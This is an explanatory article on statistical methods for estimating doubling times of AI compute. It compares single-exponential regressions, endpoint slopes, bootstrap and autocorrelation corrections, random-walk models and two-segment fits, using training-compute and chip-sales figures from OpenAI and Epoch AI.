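# Fitting doubling times to compute trends: straight lines, breaks, hyperbolic curves and the choice of period

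## Compute data and what a doubling time says

A doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. People who study the growth of computing power in AI usually summarize it with a doubling time. They collect dated estimates, such as the amount of computation used to train each of several dozen well-known models, fit a curve to them, and convert its slope into a number of months. Forecasters then extend the curve. A single doubling time can summarize growth over many factors of ten, but it depends a good deal on which estimates, years and curve the analyst picked.

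The best-known case concerns training compute, the total number of operations used to train one model. OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018) estimated that training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Four years later, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues fitted 98 models from 2010 to 2022 in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) and found a doubling time of 5.6 months. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps public databases of AI models and chips, summarised the same work under the same title (2022) and gave the figure as "closer to 6 months". The two datasets overlap for more than five years and rest on the same estimation methods, so the disagreement comes mostly from the choice of period and models. Over five years, training compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months, but about 1,000-fold if it doubles every six months.

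### Three kinds of compute data

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly additions and multiplications, used to train a model. Each model appears on the chart as one dot at its publication date. OpenAI preferred this quantity to the speed of a single chip or the size of the biggest data centre because it expected compute per model to correlate best with how powerful the best models are. The count covers only the final training run. Developers often train a model several times while they adjust its settings, but papers seldom report those runs, and Sevilla and colleagues leave them out.

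Computing capacity is a speed, measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and it describes machines rather than models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of quarterly sales since 2022, gives capacity in H100-equivalents. This figure is the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divided by the same number for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, and multiplied by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The database counts all chips sold, including any that have not been switched on or have since been retired. Most of its 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

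Even for compute capacity alone, the growth rate depends on what the analyst counts. Quarterly chip sales are a flow, and all the chips in existence are a stock. The two grow at the same rate only if sales have grown steadily for a long time; when sales growth drops, the stock slows more gradually. Other analysts track the record for the largest single data centre, which has doubled every seven months since August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. The growth rate also depends on the unit. A November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grows 2.6x in a year, a doubling time of just under nine months, and that "agentic inference capacity", the capacity to run AI agents, grows 4.6x, a doubling time of about five and a half months.

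Price-performance is the FLOP/s that a fixed sum of money buys. Epoch AI calculates a version of it by adding up the performance of all the AI chips sold in a quarter and dividing by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. This is an average weighted by spending, so it rises when buyers move to a newer generation of chips, even if no chip's price changes. It has doubled every 1.7 years since 2023, which is far slower than the other two.

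A doubling time for one of these quantities cannot be used for another, because some of them are products of others. A machine's speed is the money spent on hardware times price-performance. Training compute is that speed times running time times the share of peak speed that the training run achieves. Each of these inputs has its own growth rate, and multiplying their growth factors (the multiples by which they grow in a year) gives the growth factor of the result.

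Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5x per year from 2019 to 2025, while the compute of the largest training runs had grown 4.2x per year. Most of the gap comes from differences in what the two rates measure. Companies carry out nearly all large training runs, and the performance of company-owned machines grew 2.7x per year. Measuring each of those machines in its fastest number format, rather than all of them at 16-bit precision, raises that to 3.0x. Training runs also got 1.4x longer each year, and 3.0 times 1.4 is 4.2. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow to about 3.0x per year even if machine performance kept growing at the same rate. Projecting training compute at the supercomputer rate of 2.5x gives growth of about 100x in five years, while the training-run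 trend gives about 1,300x.

### The log scale and the conversions

The line that Sevilla and colleagues fitted for 2010 to 2022 climbs from about 10¹⁵ to 6 × 10²² FLOP. On a linear axis, almost everything before 2020 would lie flat along the bottom. A log scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the step from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ is as tall as the step from 10²² to 10²³. It also suits the errors in the data, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two is off by the same height anywhere on the chart.

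On such a scale, constant growth is a straight line. Suppose a quantity starts at C₀ and grows at a continuous rate r per year, so that

C(t) = C₀eʳᵗ.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln C(t) = ln C₀ + rt,

the equation of a straight line in t with slope r. If the dots bend upwards away from the line, the doubling time is shrinking. If they sag below it, the doubling time is getting longer.

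Authors report the slope in four different forms, which all carry the same information:

- the continuous rate, r;
- the growth factor, g = eʳ, as in "4x per year";
- orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs) per year, log₁₀ g;
- the doubling time T, which solves eʳᵀ = 2, so that T = ln 2 / r in years, or 12 ln 2 / ln g in months.

| Growth factor per year | Continuous rate r | OOMs per year | Doubling time (months) | Growth over five years |
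|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 0.92 | 0.40 | 9.1 | 98x |
| 3.3x | 1.19 | 0.52 | 7.0 | 390x |
| 4.1x | 1.41 | 0.61 | 5.9 | 1,200x |
| 5.3x | 1.67 | 0.72 | 5.0 | 4,200x |
| 11.5x | 2.44 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 200,000x |

The last column shows why small differences in doubling time matter. Epoch AI fitted growth of 3.3x a year to quarterly chip sales since 2022 and, in a later analysis, 2.5x a year to sales since 2024. The two-month difference between those doubling times produces a fourfold difference in the five-year projections.

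When two quantities are multiplied, their continuous growth rates add, but their doubling times do not. Company supercomputers growing 3.0x per year double every 7.6 months, and run lengths growing 1.4x per year double every 24.7 months. Their continuous rates are 1.10 and 0.34 per year, so the product grows at 1.44 per year and doubles every 5.8 months.

Rounding a growth rate can introduce large errors. OpenAI also describes its trend as roughly a factor of 10 each year, which gives a doubling time of 3.6 months instead of 3.4 and halves the growth over five years. Sevilla and colleagues give slopes to one decimal place, and 0.6 OOMs per year could mean a doubling time anywhere from 5.6 to 6.6 months, so their doubling times are the better figures to use. Conversion mistakes also occur, as in a footnote in Pilz and colleagues that converts a doubling time of 1.87 years to growth of 2.35x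 per year, although the arithmetic shown beside it is correct and gives 1.45x.

### How a training-compute figure is made

Some developers publish the training compute of their models. Analysts estimate it for other models in one of two ways, both of which OpenAI used in 2018 and Epoch AI still uses.

One way is to count operations. A neural network handles each training example in a forward pass, which produces an output, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust the network's parameters (the numbers it learns). Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* puts the cost of a backward pass at about twice that of a forward pass, which gives:

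training compute = 3 × operations per forward pass × number of examples × number of epochs

An epoch is one run through the whole dataset. For transformer language models, now the standard type, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the formula becomes 6 × parameters × tokens × epochs.

The other way starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation

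Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised peak speed that a training run achieves. It falls well below one because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Papers often omit it, so the analyst has to guess. OpenAI typically assumed 33% for graphics processors (GPUs) and 17% for ordinary processors. Epoch AI often assumed 10% for the 2022 dataset, and sometimes had to guess the GPU model from the paper's year. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its current database, gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs. It recommends counting operations wherever the details allow, to avoid having to guess utilisation.

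OpenAI worked one example both ways. AlexNet is the image-recognition network of 2012 that many people take as the start of the deep learning era. The unit is the petaflop/s-day: 10¹⁵ operations per second kept up for a day, or about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Counting operations:

1.2 million images × 90 epochs × 0.75 billion add-multiplies × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP = 0.0054 petaflop/s-days

The 2 is there because an add-multiply is two operations, and the 3 covers the forward and backward passes. (The inputs as printed multiply to 4.9 × 10¹⁷; presumably OpenAI rounded one of them for display.) From the hardware:

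2 GPUs × 0.00158 petaflop/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP = 0.0058 petaflop/s-days

The 5.5 days is the midpoint of the "five to six days" in the AlexNet paper. The two answers are within 8% of each other, which is closer than the method can be expected to give. With a utilisation of 10%, the second calculation would have given 0.0017.

The two estimates agree less closely for other models, though still well. For VGG, another image network, OpenAI got 0.098 petaflop/s-days by counting and 0.12 from the hardware. For Neural Architecture Search, a method that trains thousands of small networks to find a good design, it got 22 and 31. When Epoch AI ran both methods on a handful of models, the results differed by at most a factor of 1.7. This is good evidence that the arithmetic is sound, but the check is only possible for models whose developers disclosed enough to use both methods, and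 the worst errors are likely to be among the other models. For example, OpenAI estimated that the production version of Google's neural machine translation system had used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the documented one, so it multiplied the documented model's compute by the square root of 10 × 100, about 32, and got 79 petaflop/s-days.

### How large the errors are and what they do to a slope

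OpenAI aimed for its estimates of training compute to be accurate within a factor of 2 to 3 for models after 2012, and within an order of magnitude for the older models it added later, whose papers often omit computational details. Sevilla and colleagues expect most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two. Epoch AI's current database labels each entry "confident", "likely" or "speculative", with 90% bounds of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 either way, respectively. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 is labelled speculative because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about its hardware and training time. A factor of 31 is about five doublings, or two and a half years of growth at six months per doubling.

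When the training compute of a recent model is undisclosed, Epoch AI sometimes estimates it from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of scores against training compute for models where it knows both, then reads off the compute that matches the model's score. This method would overstate the compute of a model trained with unusually efficient algorithms, which would need less compute to reach the same score. Epoch AI tries to limit this error by comparing models of similar efficiency.

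The effect of these errors on a doubling time depends on whether they drift. Independent errors scatter the dots around the line and widen the uncertainty, but with enough models they tend to cancel in the slope. Errors that change steadily with time tilt the line. Utilisation is the obvious candidate for such drift, since the rates Epoch AI collected run from 25% for GPT-3, released in 2020, to 56.5% for Google's later LaMDA. If real utilisation doubled over ten years while analysts assumed it was constant, they would miss one doubling. If there were 21 doublings in that time, they would report a doubling time of six months instead of 5.7, which is a modest bias for a fairly bad mistake.

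Measurement error is a poor explanation for the gap between doubling times of 3.4 and six months. OpenAI found a 300,000-fold increase in compute between AlexNet in September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, in October 2017. That is 18.2 doublings in 61 months. If OpenAI had underestimated AlexNet's compute by a factor of three and overestimated AlphaGo Zero's by the same factor, the true increase would be about 33,000-fold, or 15 doublings, and the doubling time would still be only 4.1 months.

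## Fitting a single exponential

Analysts fit a simple exponential, meaning growth at one constant rate, by ordinary linear regression on a log scale. The regression gives a slope and an estimate of how far off that slope might be. The error estimate matters as much as the slope because a six-month doubling time from two years of data is a much weaker finding than the same doubling time from twelve years.

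### Regression on the logarithm

Take n models with publication dates tᵢ, in years, and training compute Cᵢ. The analyst replaces each compute figure with its logarithm, yᵢ = log₁₀ Cᵢ, and assumes that

yᵢ = a + btᵢ + eᵢ.

Here a sets the height of the line, b is its slope in OOMs per year, and eᵢ is the error, the vertical distance between a model's dot and the true line. Least squares picks the a and b that minimise the sum of the squared vertical distances. The resulting slope is

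b̂ = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²,

where t̄ and ȳ are the average date and the average log compute. A model's influence on the slope is proportional to its distance in time from the average date, so models from the middle of the period hardly affect it.

The distances from the dots to the fitted line are the residuals. Their typical size is the scatter,

s = √(Σ residual² / (n − 2)),

and the standard error of the slope is

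SE = s / √Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

The slope's standard error (SE) is roughly how far the fitted slope b̂ would typically miss the true one in a fresh set of models with the same dates. With more than a few dozen models, b̂ ± 1.645 SE is a 90% interval. The doubling time is about 3.61/b̂ months. Because this is a reciprocal, the analyst should convert each end of the slope's interval separately, and the resulting interval for the doubling time is lopsided. If the slope's interval includes zero, the doubling time has no upper limit.

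Epoch AI ran this regression on 428 notable models published since 2010 (n = 428). Models count as notable if they meet Epoch's criteria for citations, performance, historical importance or use. The slope was 4.7x per year, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, although the headline above the chart still gives 4.4x. This slope equals 0.67 OOMs per year, or a doubling time of 5.4 months with an interval of 5.0 to 5.7 months. The line explains 60% of the variance in log compute (R² = 0.60), and the interval can be checked from R² and n. In a regression on one variable, the slope divided by its standard error equals √(R²(n − 2)/(1 − R²)), which is about 25 here. The standard error is therefore 0.027 OOMs per year, which gives an interval of 4.25x to 5.2x, matching the published one to within rounding.

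The other 40% of the variance is scatter. In an earlier fit to 333 notable models, Epoch AI found a mean squared error of 3.27 on held-out models. If the units are squared OOMs, as the width of the slope's interval suggests, the typical model lies about 1.8 OOMs from the line, a factor of more than 60. Most of this scatter comes from real differences between models. Google's FLAN 137B and a small language model called PermuteFormer appeared three days apart in September 2021, and FLAN had used about 700,000 times as much compute. Measurement error would account for only about a ninth of the squared scatter even if every estimate had the factor-of-ten error bounds that Epoch AI gives to records it labels "likely".

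### Joining the first and last points

A quicker way to get a growth rate is to subtract the first model's log compute from the last model's and divide by the length of the period, L. This ignores all the models in between. Each of the two points has an error with variance s², so the variance of this slope is 2s²/L². For a regression on n evenly spaced points, Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² is about nL²/12, so the variance of the slope is about 12s²/(nL²). The endpoint variance is larger by a factor of n/6. With 240 models that is a factor of 40, and the standard error is more than six times as large.

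Epoch AI's table of the 428 models shows how much this matters. Each pair below starts in 2010 and ends in the summer or early autumn of 2025.

| Method | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on all 428 models | 4.7x | 5.4 | 2,300x |
| Feedforward NN (May 2010) to Qwen3-Max (September 2025) | 4.9x | 5.2 | 3,000x |
| RNN LM (September 2010) to gpt-oss-20b (August 2025) | 3.0x | 7.7 | 230x |
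| Feedforward NN (May 2010) to Grok 4 (July 2025) | 6.3x | 4.5 | 10,000x |

Using only the first and last models happens to give nearly the same answer as the regression, but moving the start by four months and the end by one month cuts the five-year projection by a factor of 13. This method is less risky when both endpoints are the same kind of model, such as the record-holders of their day, because there is less scatter among such models. The answer still depends on two compute estimates, either of which could be several times too high or too low.

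### Why short periods say little

Suppose analysts can find k models for every year of data, so that n = kL. The standard error of the regression slope becomes

SE ≈ s√(12/k) / L^(3/2).

Halving the period multiplies the error by about 2.8, partly because it leaves half as many models and partly because the same vertical scatter can tilt the line further over a shorter baseline.

With a scatter of 1 OOM and 20 models a year, twelve years of data give 240 models and a standard error of about 0.02 OOMs per year, while two years give 40 models and a standard error of 0.27. If both fits have a slope of 0.6 OOMs per year, both give a doubling time of six months, but the 90% interval is 5.7 to 6.4 months for the twelve-year fit and 3.4 to 24 months for the two-year fit. Collecting more models is a poor remedy, because the two-year fit would need 216 times as many models per year, or more than 4,000,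 to match the precision of the twelve-year fit.

Real data give much the same result. Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models grew 4.1x per year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x) for those published between 2010 and May 2024, and 4.4x per year (1.5x to 11.8x) for those published between February 2022 and May 2024. These intervals correspond to doubling times of 5.5 to 6.4 months for the long period and 3.4 to about 20 months for the short one. The short period has more models per year than the worked example but also more scatter, and the two differences roughly cancel.

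Epoch AI took the similarity of the two estimates as a sign that the earlier trend had held. The recent data support that only weakly, because their interval includes both the 11.5x per year that corresponds to OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and growth so slow that compute would take more than a year and a half to double. The case for continuity rests mainly on the long fit, which gets most of its leverage from the length of the period before 2022.

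Small samples cause the same problem over longer periods. When Epoch AI looked only at OpenAI's flagship GPT models, it had five data points and estimated growth of 10.9x per year, with an interval of 4.0x to 62.6x. That interval corresponds to a doubling time of between two and six months.

An analyst can also reduce the error by choosing models that scatter less. Epoch AI's frontier models are those that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. They are a small subset of the notable models, but their scatter is only about 0.9 OOMs, so their growth rate from 2010 to May 2024 has a narrower interval, 4.9x to 5.7x, than the rate for all notable models. However, this rate measures only how fast the largest models grew.

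### Bootstrap intervals

The formula for the standard error assumes that the scatter is equally large at all dates. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis avoids this assumption with a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. Draw 333 models at random from the 333 in the dataset, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Fit the line to this resample and record its slope.
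3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Sort the slopes. The 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th.

The spread of the 1,000 slopes shows how much the estimate depends on which models are in the sample. If a few models strongly affect the slope, it will differ between resamples that leave them out and resamples that include them several times, which widens the interval. For a large dataset and a simple line, the interval is usually close to the one the formula gives.

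Resampling cannot reveal an error that all the models share. If analysts overestimate the compute of every recent model by a factor of two, every resample contains the same mistake. The bootstrap also treats each model as an independent draw, as the standard error formula does.

### Errors that persist from one date to the next

Errors are independent if knowing that one point is above the line doesn't help predict whether the next one will be too. In many series, they aren't independent. For example, chip price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). A quarter below the long-run line is likely to follow another one below it. Statisticians call this autocorrelation and measure it with a coefficient φ, the correlation between one period's error and the next period's.

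Positive autocorrelation makes the data less informative than the number of points suggests, because neighbouring points partly repeat each other. It also produces long runs above or below the line, and a run at either end of the series looks like a trend. The standard treatment comes from environmental science. Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, studied linear trends in monthly measurements of quantities such as ozone and ultraviolet radiation. They showed that for a given amount of scatter, autocorrelation multiplies the standard error of the slope by about

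√((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)).

At φ = 0.5 the factor is 1.73. In one of their examples, an analyst who ignored autocorrelation of that size would expect to detect a trend with 16 years of data when it actually takes 23. At φ = 0.6 the factor reaches 2, which agrees with Kirchner's (1996) warning in *Data Analysis Toolkit #11* that above this level the true error of a slope is more than twice the usual estimate. The slope itself remains unbiased, so the analyst can't see the problem by looking at the fitted line.

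Epoch AI's fit to quarterly chip sales since 2022 gives growth of 3.3x per year, with an interval of 2.7x to 4.1x calculated from the ordinary standard error. If the errors had an autocorrelation of 0.5, the interval would widen to roughly 2.3x to 4.7x, and the doubling time would range from 5.3 to 10 months instead of six to eight. The 0.5 is only illustrative, because about 16 quarters of data are too few to measure φ well.

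One correction is to estimate the correlations between errors and include them in the regression formula. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Trend Determination* points out that the fit may still show a spurious trend, but with an uncertainty large enough to keep the analyst from believing it. *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023), written for people who study ozone trends, recommends another correction, the moving block bootstrap. It resamples runs of consecutive observations instead of single points, which preserves the correlation within each run.

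Another common choice is the Newey-West method, which keeps the ordinary slope and adjusts only its standard error for correlations up to a chosen lag. In simulations for *Multiple-group (Controlled) Interrupted Time Series Analysis with Higher-Order Autoregressive Errors* (2026), Newey-West intervals contained the true value less often than they should have, particularly when errors were highly persistent. The simulations also tested the Prais-Winsten method, which adjusts the data for autocorrelation before fitting the line. It had larger standard errors, even in series of 100 periods.

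### Progress as a random walk

Autocorrelated errors eventually fade, and the series returns to its line. It is also possible that there is no fixed line to return to. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Each year the log cost changes by a constant amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock nₜ with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so after an unusually large drop in cost, the next forecast starts from the lower cost and keeps the same slope, whereas a regression forecast would return to the old line.

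This changes the best way to estimate the growth rate. The natural estimate of μ is the average of the annual changes, and when those changes are added up, every intermediate value cancels:

μ̂ = (y_last − y_first)/m,

where m is the number of years. So joining the endpoints, which wastes nearly all the data when errors are independent, is the right method for a random walk. The standard error is K/√m. It shrinks with the square root of the period's length, much more slowly than the regression error, and measuring the series more often within the same period does not reduce it.

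A forecast τ years ahead then has an error variance of K²(τ + τ²/m), if K is known. The first term comes from future shocks, which accumulate even if the drift is known exactly. The second comes from the error in the estimated drift. Farmer and Lafond's series for transistor prices covers 38 years, with a drift of −0.50 per year on the natural log scale (a halving every 17 months) and a K of 0.24. For a ten-year forecast, uncertainty about the drift alone gives a standard error equivalent to a factor of about 1.5. Including future shocks raises that factor to about 2.4.

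To test the model, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies, including transistors, hard disks, solar panels and many chemicals. Each forecast used only the five most recent annual changes in cost. They compared 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, with the actual costs. The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Most of that difference disappeared when they allowed each year's shock to correlate with the next year's. On average, the random walk forecast better than a regression on time, especially over short horizons.

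This is good evidence about costs, but less direct evidence about compute. The 53 technologies were the ones, out of 66, with a statistically significant improvement. Chip sales are also a form of production, and Farmer and Lafond thought production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth.

Training compute also differs from a cost series because its data points are separate projects. A small university model published in June does not lower the starting point for a large company's model in July, so much of the scatter is close to independent, and regression is the better tool for averaging it out. But the budgets and chip supplies behind many of the models rise and fall together, and adding more models from the same years cannot average out those shared movements. The true uncertainty in a training-compute slope is therefore probably larger than the published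 intervals, though nobody can estimate the difference from the data points alone. Chip sales are successive values of one total, so the random walk deserves more weight for them.

### A precise slope on the wrong curve

All these intervals measure the uncertainty in the slope on the assumption that growth follows one straight line on the log scale. More data will narrow them even if growth has changed speed, because the regression still fits a single line and estimates its slope more precisely.

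For example, a single line fitted to Epoch AI's data on frontier models from 2010 to May 2024 gives growth of 5.3x per year, with a 90% interval of 4.9x to 5.7x. Five-year projections from the two ends of that interval differ by a factor of about two. When Epoch AI let the growth rate change once, it found 4.2x per year after 2018, well outside the interval. Five-year projections at 5.3x and 4.2x differ by a factor of 3.2, so the choice of curve mattered more than the uncertainty in the slope. Chip sales have a similar problem, since the single-line interval of 2.7x to 4.1x contains neither the roughly 6x growth of 2023 nor the 2.5x since 2024 that Epoch AI reported in November 2026.

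An analyst could add a curvature term to the regression and test whether it differs from zero, but over a limited period a gentle curve looks much like a line. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) gives a correlation of 0.97 between time and its square for the climate record. Estimating the slope at the same time makes the standard error of the squared term about four times as large. With a gentler form of curvature, time multiplied by its logarithm, the error is about 20 times as large. Data that determine an average growth rate well may therefore contain little information about whether the rate is changing. Epoch AI found signs that growth in chip sales had slowed further since 2024, but they were not statistically significant. With less than three years of quarterly figures, a real slowdown could easily fail to reach significance.

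## Two straight segments on a log scale

The simplest way to let a growth rate change is to draw two straight lines on the log scale instead of one. Three procedures do this. Their results are hard to tell apart on a chart, but the procedures use the data differently and can give different doubling times for the same series.

### Three models that look alike

As before, y is the base-10 logarithm of the quantity and t is the date in years.

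A two-segment interpolation joins three anchor points, (t₀, y₀), (t₁, y₁) and (t₂, y₂):

y = y₀ + (y₁ − y₀)(t − t₀)/(t₁ − t₀) from t₀ to t₁,

y = y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)(t − t₁)/(t₂ − t₁) from t₁ to t₂.

The analyst chooses the three dates, and the middle one is the knot. The three free parameters are the levels at those dates, which the three anchor points determine exactly. The other observations have no effect on the lines.

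A kinked exponential is a regression on all the data:

y = a + bt + d(t − τ)₊ + e.

The term (t − τ)₊ is zero before the break point τ and equals t − τ afterwards, so the slope is b before the break and b + d after it. The two lines meet at the break because the extra term starts from zero. The model has four free parameters (a, b, d and τ), or three if the analyst fixes the break point in advance. As Muggeo (2008) describes in *segmented*, the usual way to fit the model is to try many break points, run an ordinary regression for each and keep the best. But that regression treats the break point as known in advance, which can make the standard errors of the slopes too small. Muggeo's software instead estimates the break point together with the slopes and gives a standard error for it. In one example, the risk of Down syndrome is flat up to a mother's age of about 31 and rises after that,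 and the break point has a standard error of 0.7 years.

A discontinuous exponential also allows a jump. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* writes it in a form equivalent to

y = a + bt + jD + d(t − τ)D + e,

where D is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and j is the size of the jump. This has five free parameters, or four with a known break date. It amounts to fitting a separate line to each period, with nothing to make the lines meet.

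### OpenAI's two eras

OpenAI's original chart of training compute began in 2012. An addendum in November 2019 added ten older results, going back to the perceptron, an early neural network, in 1959. OpenAI found that compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at about that rate. After 2012 compute doubled every 3.4 months, about seven times as fast. OpenAI described these periods as "two distinct eras". Booms and busts in AI funding before 2012 seemed to have had little effect on the trend.

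The modern figure comes from a line of best fit, not from joining two points. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* reproduces the original caption, which gives the line's doubling time as 3.43 months. OpenAI fitted that line before it added the older results, so the line was not constrained to meet the earlier trend in 2012. The two eras are therefore closest to a discontinuous exponential with a break date that the analysts chose themselves.

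OpenAI's older estimates are few and rough, but a larger dataset shows a similar pattern. Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 21.3 months for 19 models before 2010 and 5.6 months from 2010 on. Moving the break to 2012 changed these to 19.6 and 5.7 months. They also saw no obvious jump at the transition, but the data determine the size of any jump much less well than the two growth rates. With a break in 2010, the earlier line ends at about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP and the later one starts at 10¹⁵, five times higher. With a break in 2012, the values are 3 × 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷, and the later line starts more than 30 times higher. Ordinary growth between the last model of one period and the first of the next explains some of the gap between the lines.

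Epoch AI has also suggested that growth may have accelerated smoothly over the whole period, with no break. An artificial example, where the true curve is known, shows the result of fitting two straight segments to such a series.

### A smooth curve cut in two

Suppose that a quantity has a true doubling time of

T(t) = (2040 − t)/20 years.

The doubling time falls steadily from four years in 1960 to two in 2000 and one in 2020. There is no noise, and nothing special happens at any date. (This is hyperbolic growth, which would become infinite in 2040.) The quantity goes through 1/T doublings per year, so the number of doublings between dates t₁ and t₂ is

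N = ∫ 20/(2040 − t) dt = 20 ln[(2040 − t₁)/(2040 − t₂)].

From 1960 to 2020 that makes 20 ln 4 = 27.7 doublings, or growth of about 220 million-fold.

Now interpolate with a knot in 2000. Each segment happens to contain 20 ln 2 = 13.9 doublings. The first takes 40 years, for a doubling time of 2.89 years, and the second takes 20 years, for a doubling time of 1.44 years. If the second line continues to 2030, it adds 10/1.44 = 6.9 doublings, which is growth of about 120x. The same calculation for other knots gives:

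| Curve through the 1960 and 2020 values | Earlier doubling time (years) | Later doubling time (years) | Growth from 2020 to 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 2.16 | 2.16 | 25x |
| Knot in 1990 | 3.19 | 1.64 | 70x |
| Knot in 2000 | 2.89 | 1.44 | 120x |
| Knot in 2010 | 2.55 | 1.23 | 280x |
| True curve | 4.0 in 1960 | 1.0 in 2020 | 15,000x |

Two segments do better than one line, but all three forecasts are far too low, and several separate things have gone wrong.

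The growth rate roughly doubles at the knot whether the knot is in 1990, 2000 or 2010. Someone who saw only the 1990 version might well look for a cause in that year. The mistake would seldom show up in real data, because with the knot in 2000 the two lines stay within a factor of 2.3 of the true curve, whereas the typical frontier model lies about a factor of eight from its trend line.

*TasteVal* (2026), which compares the experimental research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, fitted a single straight line to a measure it calls the compute multiplier. The residuals were negative in the middle of the period and positive at both ends. *TasteVal* took this as a sign of slow growth followed by fast growth, and a search then placed a break in December 2025. But a smoothly accelerating curve would leave the same pattern, so the residuals are good evidence against a single line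 but little help in choosing between a break and a curve. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges a similar limit in its own method for detecting accelerations, which assumes a single break even though real accelerations might be more continuous.

The later slope is also out of date, because it averages over the whole segment while growth is accelerating. With the knot in 2000, the later doubling time is 1.44 years, which was the true value in 2011, so a forecaster projecting from 2020 would be using a rate that is nine years old. The lag is about 13 years for the 1990 knot and five for the 2010 knot. Regression doesn't remove it. A discontinuous exponential with a break in 2000, fitted to closely spaced points on the same curve, gives a later doubling time of 1.47 years and a 16% jump that isn't in the curve.

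The lag explains only part of the shortfall. The fit with a knot in 2000 gives a forecast for 2030 that is about 120 times too low. A forecaster who knew the true rate in 2020, one doubling per year, and held it constant would predict growth of 1,024x by 2030. That forecast would still be about 15 times too low, because growth accelerates after 2020 and no straight line can represent acceleration. The outdated slope accounts for the remaining factor of about eight.

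The choice of knot changes the ten-year forecast by a factor of four with identical data. A late knot looks best in the example because a shorter final segment stays closer to the present, but with noisy data a short segment gives a much less certain slope. In Epoch AI's kinked fit to notable models, the best estimate of recent growth was 5.6x per year, but the 90% interval ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x. Epoch chose a new break date for each bootstrap resample, and those dates ranged from 2013 to late 2023. A break in late 2023 leaves only a few months of data to estimate the final slope.

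### Jumps and missing error bars

A jump in level can look like a change of rate. Suppose a series doubles every two years from 2000 to 2020, but also jumps tenfold in 2015. Straight lines between the values for 2000, 2010 and 2020 give the right doubling time for the first decade. The second decade contains five ordinary doublings plus 3.3 from the jump, which gives a doubling time of 1.2 years. Extending the second line to 2030 gives 320x growth over the next decade, compared with 32x on the underlying trend, because it implicitly includes another tenfold jump.

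A kinked exponential has a similar problem because its lines must meet, so it can fit a jump only by changing slope. Epoch AI's frontier data include two outliers, AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, which used far more compute than other models of their time. With these included, a kinked exponential gives recent growth of 3.3x per year and a discontinuous exponential gives 4.4x. The doubling times are 6.9 and 5.7 months, and the five-year projections are about 400x and 1,600x. Presumably the kinked line cannot drop suddenly after the AlphaGo systems, so the fit spreads the drop over several years as slower growth. Without the two outliers, the estimates are closer, at 4.2x and 4.8x.

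A discontinuous exponential fits jumps better, but the extra parameter makes the slopes less certain. With few points on either side of the break, a modest change of slope can fit about as well as a modest jump.

Interpolation has a further weakness, which is that it gives no error estimate. Three points determine three levels, so there are no residuals from which to calculate one. That does not make the slope exact. Suppose that the anchor points in the worked example had the scatter of Epoch AI's frontier models, about 0.9 OOMs. With a knot in 2010, the standard error of the later slope would be

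0.9 × √2 / 10 = 0.13 OOMs per year,

compared with a slope of 0.24. The 90% interval for the later doubling time would then run from eight months to more than eight years. Nobody could see this from the chart, which would look just as tidy as before.

The two regression models produce intervals, which should account for uncertainty in the break date. *TasteVal* does this for its post-break doubling time by choosing the break date again in each bootstrap draw. But it holds the date fixed for the shaded bands around its fitted lines, so those bands leave out that uncertainty.

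### When the break is real

All of these faults arise only if the true curve is smooth. In some series the growth rate does change abruptly, and fitting a smooth curve to them is misleading.

Suppose a quantity doubles every two years from 1960 to 2010 and every six months after that. It doubles 25 times in the first 50 years and 20 times in the next ten. Two segments with a knot in 2010 recover both rates exactly. For comparison, we can fit two segments by least squares to closely spaced log values of a smooth curve whose doubling time falls linearly, as in the earlier example.

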